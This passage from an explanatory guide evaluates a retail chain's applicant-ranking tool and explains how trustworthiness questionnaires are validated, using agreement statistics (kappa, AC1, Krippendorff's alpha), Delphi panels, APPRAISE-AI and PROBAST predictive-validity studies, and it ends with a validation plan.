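| Human agency and oversight | High | In the rehearsal, 13 of 20 recruiters invited an applicant without the required licence |
| Technical robustness and safety | Low | The top tens contain many more suitable applicants than random tens would; recruiters can work without the tool |
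| Privacy and data governance | Low | The contract restricts what the vendor may do with applicants' data |
| Transparency | Low | Recruiters correctly explained a sample of scores; applicants know that software ranks them |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Unclear | Selection rates are within the limit for age and employment gaps, but other results are imprecise or missing |
| Societal and environmental well-being | Low | The chain does not plan to cut recruiters' jobs |
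| Accountability | Low | The head of recruitment answers for the tool; rejected applicants can have a person read their application |

The robustness rating is based on the sample of 600 applications. The recruiters found 30% of them suitable, or about 15 of the 50 for each post. The tool had placed 80 of the 180 suitable applicants in a top ten, an average of between six and seven for each post. Ten applicants chosen at random for a post would include about three suitable ones.

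The evaluator advises against launching as planned because of the problem with human oversight, even though five of the seven ratings are low, which would make a good average. The chain can accept an imperfect ranking only if recruiters notice when it is wrong, and most of them didn't. Since training could fix this problem, she doesn't recommend returning the tool. More training won't resolve the doubts about fairness, so the opinion has to state them openly.

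### What a justified opinion contains

A reader who disagrees with the opinion should be able to find the exact step where they part ways with the evaluator. For that, the opinion has to state:

- **The system and its use**, including the version, so that nobody applies the conclusion to something else.
- **The evidence seen and not seen.** Without the second half, readers may assume that the evaluator checked everything.
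- **The decisive findings**, which are the two or three results that would have led to a different conclusion if they had been different.
- **The trade-offs**, with who gains and who loses from each.
- **The confidence** in each main finding. A single level for the whole opinion would hide the difference between selection rates and error rates.
- **Any dissent**, in terms the dissenter accepts.
- **The conditions** of approval, each specific enough that someone can check whether the chain has met it.
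- **What would change the opinion**, so that later results can overturn it without a new argument about standards.

For the ranking tool, a short version could read:

> The chain should not launch the ranking tool as planned but may use it under the conditions below. This opinion covers version 4.2 with automatic rejections off, used by twenty recruiters who read the top ten of about 50 applications for each shop-floor or warehouse post. We examined the vendor's documents, a trial on last year's applications and a rehearsal with all twenty recruiters. The vendor did not show us its training data or tell us who its test applicants were. We have no results by disability or ethnic origin, and none by sex for this version. Two findings decided our view. The tool's top tens contain about twice as many suitable applicants as random tens would, where "suitable" means that two recruiters thought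 so after reading the application. But 13 of the twenty recruiters invited an applicant without the required licence, so we cannot yet rely on them to correct the ranking. At three minutes per application, reading only the top tens saves about 800 hours a year. However, 16,000 applications may go unread, and applicants over 50 reach a top ten 3.75 percentage points less often than others. The head of recruitment accepts differences of up to five points. The adviser from the jobseekers' charity would allow only two, which the tool exceeds, because many older applicants have already been rejected elsewhere for their age. We are fairly confident in the selection rates for age and employment gaps. We have little confidence in the error rates, since the tool may overlook suitable applicants over 50 anywhere from 11 points less often to 25 points more often than others. Before launch, the chain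 must train all twenty recruiters to overrule the ranking, repeat the rehearsal with at most two mistaken invitations, and estimate selection rates by sex. The vendor must agree to give notice before it changes the scoring model. After launch, recruiters must also read five random applications from below tenth place for each post, which will take about 100 hours a year. We would advise suspending the tool if any difference in selection rates exceeded five points. We would reassess it if an update moved more than 10 of our 200 test applicants out of the top ten, or if the chain used it for other jobs. Otherwise, this opinion expires six months after launch.

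## Checking that the questionnaire works

The chain's overall opinion depends on 41 questions, some of which the evaluator wrote herself. If the questions leave out an important way the tool could do harm, or if another team would have answered them differently, careful reasoning at the end can't correct the problem. Researchers use four main checks to find such problems.

| Check | Method | What a good result shows | What could still be wrong |
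|---|---|---|---|
| Content validity | Experts judge the questions | The questions are relevant and cover the requirement | Evaluators may read them differently |
| Inter-rater agreement | Evaluators answer separately about the same systems | The answers don't depend much on who gives them | All the evaluators may make the same mistake |
| Match with other measures | Compare results with expert ratings or an established tool | The questionnaire measures something similar | The other measure may have the same faults |
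| Predictive validity | Compare verdicts with how the systems later perform | The verdicts contain real information about future performance | The result may not hold for other systems or other kinds of harm |

### Settling the content

To check content validity, experts usually rate the relevance of each question from 1 to 4. The question's content validity index is the share of experts who choose 3 or 4. *QISCIT* (2025), which describes a test of students' knowledge of quantum information science, used a common threshold of 0.78. Its panel had 11 experts, so at least nine had to rate a question 3 or 4.

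A related measure, the content validity ratio, shows whether a question is necessary. It is the number of experts who call the question essential minus half the panel size, all divided by half the panel size. If all ten members of a panel find a question relevant but only six find it essential, the index is 1 and the ratio is (6 − 5) ÷ 5 = 0.2. The ratio is therefore more useful for shortening a list of questions. *Patient and public involvement in developing and validating an instrument* used both measures for a questionnaire on whether innovations in health and social services can spread.

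Neither number measures whether a question is missing. Ten experts could give all 41 of the chain's questions top marks without noticing that none covers applicants who photograph a paper CV. The organiser should therefore have the experts write down possible harms before they see the questions.

Panels often use the Delphi method. *An international, Delphi consensus study to identify priorities for methodological research* describes its main features as anonymity, repeated rounds and controlled feedback. Each member rates the questions alone, sees how the whole group answered, and may then change their ratings. Anonymity makes it harder for a senior lawyer to sway the others by rank. According to the reporting guidance in *Youth-developed recommendations on public health planning for future pandemics*, the organisers should also define consensus in advance. Otherwise they could stop at whichever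 round gave the result they liked.

In *Checklist Approach to Developing and Implementing AI in Clinical Settings*, Owoyemi, Osuchukwu and colleagues (2025) assessed a 45-question checklist in two Delphi rounds. They recruited 65 panellists, including doctors, nurses and AI researchers, and 35 completed the first round. A question passed if more than 80% of them rated its relevance 4 or 5 out of 5 and the interquartile range was 0, meaning that the middle half of the ratings were all the same. All but three or four of the questions passed in the first round.

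The panel's comments were much less favourable than its ratings. Several panellists found the checklist too long, and one wanted to cut it by half. The researchers reduced it to 34 questions, all of which passed the second round, and then added one more. The ratings alone would have justified keeping more than 40 questions, so the cuts were mostly due to the comments.

Similarly, 58 of the 61 statements in *Principles for Responsible AI in Health Professions Education, Research, and Care* passed in the first round, but the researchers still revised all 61 in response to comments. People who volunteer for such a panel will rarely call a question about data quality irrelevant. A Delphi process is therefore better for finding unclear wording than for proving that every surviving question is good.

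It can also miss a weak question. One of Owoyemi and colleagues' panellists recommended asking whether a policy document was complete instead of whether the team had considered one. The final checklist still includes a question about whether the team has "considered steps" to address users' concerns, which has the same weakness as ALTAI's "Did you consider" questions.

A pilot instead tests whether people understand the questions, can find the evidence and finish in a reasonable time. The European Commission's pilot of ALTAI's predecessor was useful for this. Similarly, if all twenty recruiters called the chain's questionnaire clear and helpful, the chain would know that they would probably cooperate with the next assessment, but not whether a tool with good answers is fair.

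### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose two evaluators separately answer 40 questions about the ranking tool and may only choose "met" or "not met":

| | B: met | B: not met | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A: met** | 30 | 4 | 34 |
| **A: not met** | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| **Total** | 34 | 6 | 40 |

They agree on 32 of the 40 questions, or 80%. But both chose "met" most of the time, so they would often have agreed even if neither had looked at the evidence. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

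kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Each evaluator chose "met" for 34 of the 40 questions, or 85%. If their answers were unrelated, both would choose "met" for 0.85 × 0.85 = 72.25% of the questions and "not met" for 0.15 × 0.15 = 2.25%. Chance agreement is therefore 74.5%, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.745) ÷ (1 − 0.745), or about 0.22. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

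If the two had agreed on 16 "met" answers and 16 "not met" answers and disagreed on the other eight, with each answering "met" on four of them, they would still have agreed on 80% of the questions. But chance agreement would have been only 50%, so kappa would have been 0.6.

Some statisticians think kappa is too low when most answers are the same. Two alternatives give much higher values for the table above. Gwet's AC1 estimates chance agreement as twice the product of the shares of "met" and "not met" answers, which is 25.5% here, so AC1 is 0.73. Prevalence-adjusted kappa sets chance agreement at 50% when there are two possible answers, which gives 0.60.

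The choice of agreement measure can change the conclusion about how well raters agree. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), pairs of scientists judged whether 568 points made by human peer reviewers were correct, and they agreed on 84.7%. Kappa was 0.12, which counts as "slight" agreement on a common scale, while AC1 was 0.81, or "almost perfect".

The low kappa is a useful warning. At least one of the two evaluators of the ranking tool found a problem on ten questions, but both found one on only two. The head of recruitment cares most about the problems, and which ones she hears about depends heavily on who did the assessment. An evaluator should therefore publish the whole table, or at least the number of shared "not met" answers, alongside any coefficient. The chain's own pairs agreed on 29 of 41 questions (71%) before they compared reasons, but that figure can't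 be judged without knowing how often they answered "met".

When answers are graded, the distance between two evaluators' scores also matters, so weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses. In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), two assessors scored 30 security controls from 0 to 3. They gave the same score to 60% and were within one point on 96.7%. Weighted kappa was 0.58 when the penalty was proportional to the distance between scores, and 0.73 when it was proportional to the square of that distance. Disagreements were concentrated among controls that documents described but for which the assessors had no separate item to inspect. The chain would have the same difficulty if the manual described a warning for doubtful scores but nobody had seen it on screen.

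Agreement can be good when the answers vary and the evidence is in the text being scored. For *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025), volunteers scored reports on how developers and others had evaluated AI models. Pairs of volunteers gave the same score in 85.4% of 390 comparisons, almost the same rate as the scientists who judged peer reviews. But the chance-corrected coefficients were higher, at 0.75 and 0.83 for the two kinds of report, partly because this coefficient, too, counts near misses as partial agreement.

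### High ratings, agreement near zero

TERE4AI is a program that reads an AI system's documentation and writes out what the EU's AI Act requires of that system. In *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation*, Siqueira de Cerqueira, Kemell and colleagues (2026) tried it on a tool that ranks résumés and a program that analyses medical scans. Five experts in AI ethics then rated a random sample of 37 of the legal requirements it wrote. Their ratings show a problem that can also affect trustworthiness questionnaires.

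A majority of the experts gave all 37 requirements a 4 or 5 out of 5 for correctness, and a majority did the same for completeness. Of the 184 individual scores for correctness, 111 were fives, 64 were fours and nine were lower.

The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It can handle more than two raters, missing answers and ordered scales. Alpha was −0.13 for correctness, −0.12 for completeness, 0.16 for clarity, and 0.15 for whether a requirement was specific to the system.

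Alpha can be this low even if nobody thinks the work is bad. When nearly every score is a 4 or 5, the requirements' average scores hardly differ, so small disagreements between experts lower alpha a lot. Some experts were also more generous than others: one gave every requirement a 5 for correctness, while two mostly gave 4s. If one expert always gives a 5 and another always gives a 4, they disagree about every requirement even though both approve of them all, and this can push alpha below zero.

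For each criterion, both scores were 4 or higher, or both were 3 or lower, in 91–93% of the pairs. But high scores were so common that chance would have produced nearly as much agreement. Siqueira de Cerqueira and colleagues conclude that the experts rated the output highly, but that there is no evidence the experts rank the requirements alike. An AI judge agreed with the majority on correctness and completeness for all 37 requirements, but a program that always answered "high" would have done the same.

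A sixth expert returned only part of the ratings and scored clarity below 4 for nine of 17 requirements. None of the other five experts scored clarity that low for more than one of the 17. The researchers excluded the sixth expert's ratings from the main results under a rule they set after the answers came in. Including them would not have changed any majority and would have changed alpha by at most 0.03. However, the low clarity scores suggest that a different panel might have given lower ratings.

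A better test would include some requirements with deliberate errors. If the experts gave these low scores and the others high scores, alpha would rise, and readers would know that the experts could tell flawed requirements from sound ones. The chain could run a similar test by having its evaluators assess a tool with known faults. Adding flawed requirements would still not reveal whether TERE4AI had left out a legal duty, because the experts rated only the requirements they were shown.

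### APPRAISE-AI and the match with other measures

Evaluators can agree with each other without measuring the right thing, so developers check agreement and also compare a questionnaire's results with other measures. Kwong, Khondker and colleagues (2023) did both checks in *APPRAISE-AI Tool for Quantitative Evaluation of AI Studies for Clinical Decision Support*. APPRAISE-AI has 24 items and scores the quality of a clinical AI study out of 100. Two raters used it to score 28 studies of models that predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Three experts separately rated the same studies on eight criteria. Neither the raters nor the experts saw the names of the studies' authors or journals.

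| Other measure | Correlation with APPRAISE-AI |
|---|---|
| Consensus rating by the three experts | 0.82 |
| Adherence to TRIPOD, a guideline on reporting prediction models | 0.87 |
| Citations in the first three years | 0.69 |
| Number of low-risk domains on QUADAS-2, an older tool for diagnostic studies | 0.56 |

These figures look good, since a correlation of 1 would mean that both measures put the studies in exactly the same order, but two of them come from comparisons that were not fully independent. Half of APPRAISE-AI's 24 items follow TRIPOD's recommendations, so a high correlation with TRIPOD is expected. The three experts had also helped to refine APPRAISE-AI, and probably had similar ideas about quality when they rated the studies. *Measuring What Matters* (2025), which describes an index of how AI providers govern their systems, sets a better standard for such comparisons. The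 index's transparency scores should correlate with other transparency measures, but not overlap with them completely.

The two raters agreed very well. Kwong and colleagues measured this with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the studies rather than from the raters or error. The correlation was 0.91 for the total score and between 0.74 and 1.00 for single items. When the same raters scored the studies again three months later, it was 0.98. Jafari and colleagues report a pooled figure of only 0.27 for the three psychiatrists who rated AI responses about mental health.

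Kwong and colleagues suggest that hospitals could consider only models with high scores. That may be a sensible filter, but they didn't test whether those models perform better in hospitals. They also point out that even a very good model can deteriorate over time or in a new setting.

### Why reviewers disagree about PROBAST

Agreement is much lower for the original 2019 PROBAST, the tool for appraising clinical prediction models. *Systematic metareview of prediction studies demonstrates stable trends in bias* (Langenhuijsen, Janse and colleagues, 2023) analysed 139 systematic reviews that had used it. Kappa was between 0.04 and 0.26 for PROBAST's four domains and between −0.14 and 0.49 for its individual questions.

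The gap between these figures and APPRAISE-AI's 0.91 has several causes. Both of APPRAISE-AI's raters had helped to develop the tool, while PROBAST's users come from many research teams. APPRAISE-AI also awards fixed points for facts that a rater can look up. For example, a study gets one point for testing a model on held-back data from the same source and three for testing it on outside data. PROBAST reviewers have to make judgements, such as whether a study had enough patients. The two coefficients are also not directly comparable, because APPRAISE-AI's totals ranged from 33 to 67, while PROBAST has only three ratings and reviewers choose "high" for most studies, which reduces kappa.

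The effect on kappa can be large. In *Large-scale validation of the prediction model risk of bias assessment Tool (PROBAST)* (Venema, Wessler and colleagues, 2021), two reviewers applied PROBAST to 102 models. They agreed on 90% of the overall ratings, but kappa was 0.33 because almost all the ratings were "high". In a more recent study, 27 pairs of assessors rated 760 prediction models for COVID-19, and prevalence-adjusted kappa was 0.82 for the overall rating of how researchers had developed a model. With two possible ratings, 90% agreement gives a prevalence-adjusted kappa of 0.80, so the two groups may have agreed about equally well.

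Some of the disagreement is real, though, and training can reduce it. In *Inter-Rater Agreement in Assessing Risk of Bias in Melanoma Prediction Studies* (Kaiser, Pfahlberg and colleagues, 2023), six people rated 20 studies using only PROBAST's published guidance. Their agreement on the overall rating, measured by AC1, was 0.07, although a panel of 38 experts had settled PROBAST's questions through a Delphi process. After the six discussed every question and their disagreements in long meetings and wrote down decision rules for melanoma studies, their AC1 on another 22 studies was about 0.48.

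There was no untrained comparison group, so practice alone may explain part of the improvement. Agreement hardly improved in two of the four domains. Kaiser and colleagues add that high agreement within one group doesn't mean another group would reach the same ratings, because each group develops its own standard through discussion. Even if the chain trained its team for two days, it should have an outsider answer a few questions.

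Evaluators can also agree on the overall result without agreeing on individual answers, or the reverse. Two PROBAST reviewers may both rate a study high risk for different reasons, because one high-risk domain normally makes the whole study high risk. *AgentStripes* (2026), which rates the maturity of AI agents, found more agreement on individual items than on the overall level. When both the judges and the evidence files differed, pairs of assessments gave the same score to 84.1% of the items that both had rated (alpha 0.81), but the overall level matched in only 11 of 22 pairs. When new judges used the same files, the overall level matched in all eight pairs. In more than half of the differing ratings in the 22 pairs, one assessment had rated the item and the other had left it unassessed. The evidence collected can therefore affect the result as much as the choice of evaluator.

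### Does a bad rating predict bad performance?

Venema and colleagues also ran one of the few large tests of predictive validity. They used a register of models that estimate a person's risk of having or developing a cardiovascular condition, such as stroke. Other researchers had already tested 556 of these models on new groups of patients. If PROBAST works, models rated at high risk of bias should lose more performance in such tests.

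The full PROBAST took up to an hour per model, so the researchers made a short version with six of its 20 questions, including ones on sample size, missing data and whether the developers had corrected for fitting the model too closely to its own data. Among the 102 models that reviewers also rated in full, the short version identified 96 of the 98 high-risk models and wrongly flagged none of the other four. It rated 527 of the 556 models (95%) as high risk and only 20 as low risk.

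The outcome was the change in discrimination, or how well a model separates people who have or develop the condition from those who don't. Researchers measure discrimination with the AUC, which is 0.5 for a coin flip and 1 for perfect separation. If the AUC falls from 0.70 to 0.60, the model has lost half its advantage over a coin flip, so the change is −50%.

In 2022, another team published a similar test of 18 models that predict how patients recover from a traumatic brain injury.

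| Median change in discrimination on new patients | Low risk of bias | High risk of bias |
|---|---|---|
| Cardiovascular models (2021) | −0.9% (28 tests) | −11.7% (1,113 tests) |
| Brain injury models (2022) | +8% (149 tests) | −18% (45 tests) |

Both results are in the expected direction. A plausible reason is that a model with too little data can learn coincidences that don't hold for other patients, a problem several of PROBAST's questions are designed to detect. In the 2021 study, high-risk models with fewer faults also tended to lose less performance.

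The effect is modest for the cardiovascular models. After adjusting for other differences between the studies, Venema and colleagues estimate a gap of 16.8 percentage points between low-risk and high-risk models, with a margin of error of about 11 points. That is an AUC difference of 0.02 for a model that started at 0.60 and 0.07 for one that started at 0.90. In at least a quarter of the tests of high-risk models, discrimination was better on new patients than on the original ones. A model rated high-risk will therefore not necessarily fail, but the rating is a good reason to test it again.

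There were also very few low-risk models. The 28 tests in the 2021 study covered at most 20 models, and the four low-risk models in the 2022 study came from just two development studies. A few unusually good teams could have produced much of the difference. Most of the models used conventional statistics rather than modern machine learning, and the cardiovascular ones appeared between 1990 and early 2015. Moons and colleagues have since replaced the 2019 tool with PROBAST+AI, which has different questions, so its users can't assume it predicts performance as well as the old tool did.

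Discrimination, in the statistical sense of how well a model separates people who will have an outcome from those who won't, is only a small part of trustworthiness. A hiring tool's discrimination could be as good on new applicants as it was during development, while recruiters followed its mistakes and nobody answered complaints. Venema and colleagues couldn't properly test whether the predicted risks were too high or too low, because many studies didn't report enough information.

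### No comparable test of a general questionnaire

No published study appears to test in this way whether ALTAI, or any other general trustworthiness questionnaire, predicts how AI systems later behave. *Getting Ready for the EU AI Act in Healthcare* (2025) reports research in which trustworthiness assessments helped improve systems, but finds only limited evidence of how they affect long-term performance in clinics. Improving a system during an assessment is valuable, but it doesn't show that a good result predicts good behaviour.

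One obstacle to checking a questionnaire is a lack of data. Papakonstantinou and colleagues find that monitoring after deployment is largely absent, so researchers often have no later results to compare with the questionnaire's verdict. PROBAST's testers could use hundreds of published validations, but no similar collection exists for human oversight or redress.

Acting on an assessment can also make its ratings look wrong. If the chain trains its recruiters because oversight was rated a high concern, and they then catch most of the tool's mistakes, the rating might seem too pessimistic. If a company rejects a dangerous tool, nobody will find out how much harm it would have done. A predictive study therefore has to record the ratings at launch, after any repairs, and can only cover systems that organisations use.

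### A validation plan

The chain has only one hiring tool, which is too few for most of these checks. But if its trade association wanted 60 members to use the same questionnaire for their own tools, the association could run the following plan in about two years.

To check the questionnaire's content, the association recruits ten people, including recruiters, lawyers, statisticians and rejected applicants. Each first writes down three ways a hiring tool could do harm, and the organiser checks that at least one question covers each harm. The panel then rates the questions in two anonymous rounds. A question stays if at least eight panel members rate it 3 or 4 out of 4. The organiser replies in writing to every comment.

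Three members test the questionnaire's usability by trying it and recording how long it takes, which questions they misunderstand and which evidence they can't find. The association corrects these problems before it measures agreement, so that unclear wording doesn't hide deeper disagreements.

To check whether evaluators agree, the association chooses ten tools of varying quality, including two with known faults, and prepares a fixed evidence file for each. Two evaluators from different companies assess every tool independently. The association reports the full table of answers, an agreement coefficient it chose in advance, and the number of times both evaluators answered "not met". It counts "unknown" as a separate answer. If it rewrites a question, it tests the new version on other tools, because the evaluators will remember the first ten.

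**Match with other measures.** An outside statistician who hasn't seen the ratings tests the ten tools for differences between groups of applicants. Tools with worse test results should have worse fairness ratings. If the fairness ratings track the length of the vendor's manual more closely than they track the test results, the questions are measuring the amount of documentation.

**Prediction.** Before launch, each of the 60 members files its ratings with the association and agrees on what will count as a serious failure, such as a difference in selection rates above its limit. A year later, someone who doesn't know the ratings counts the failures. Suppose 20 tools went live with at least one requirement rated "high concern" and eight of them failed (40%), compared with four of the other 40 (10%). The difference would be 30 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 23 points. This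 result would be encouraging but imprecise, and the association would need data on more tools to find out which questions contributed to it. If about 20% of the tools in each group had failed, the ratings would have given members no useful warning.

The chain can test its "low concern" rating for technical robustness without waiting for the association. After launch, recruiters will read randomly chosen applications ranked below tenth place. If these are suitable as often as the top ten, the rating was wrong, and the evaluator should find out which question should have revealed the problem.
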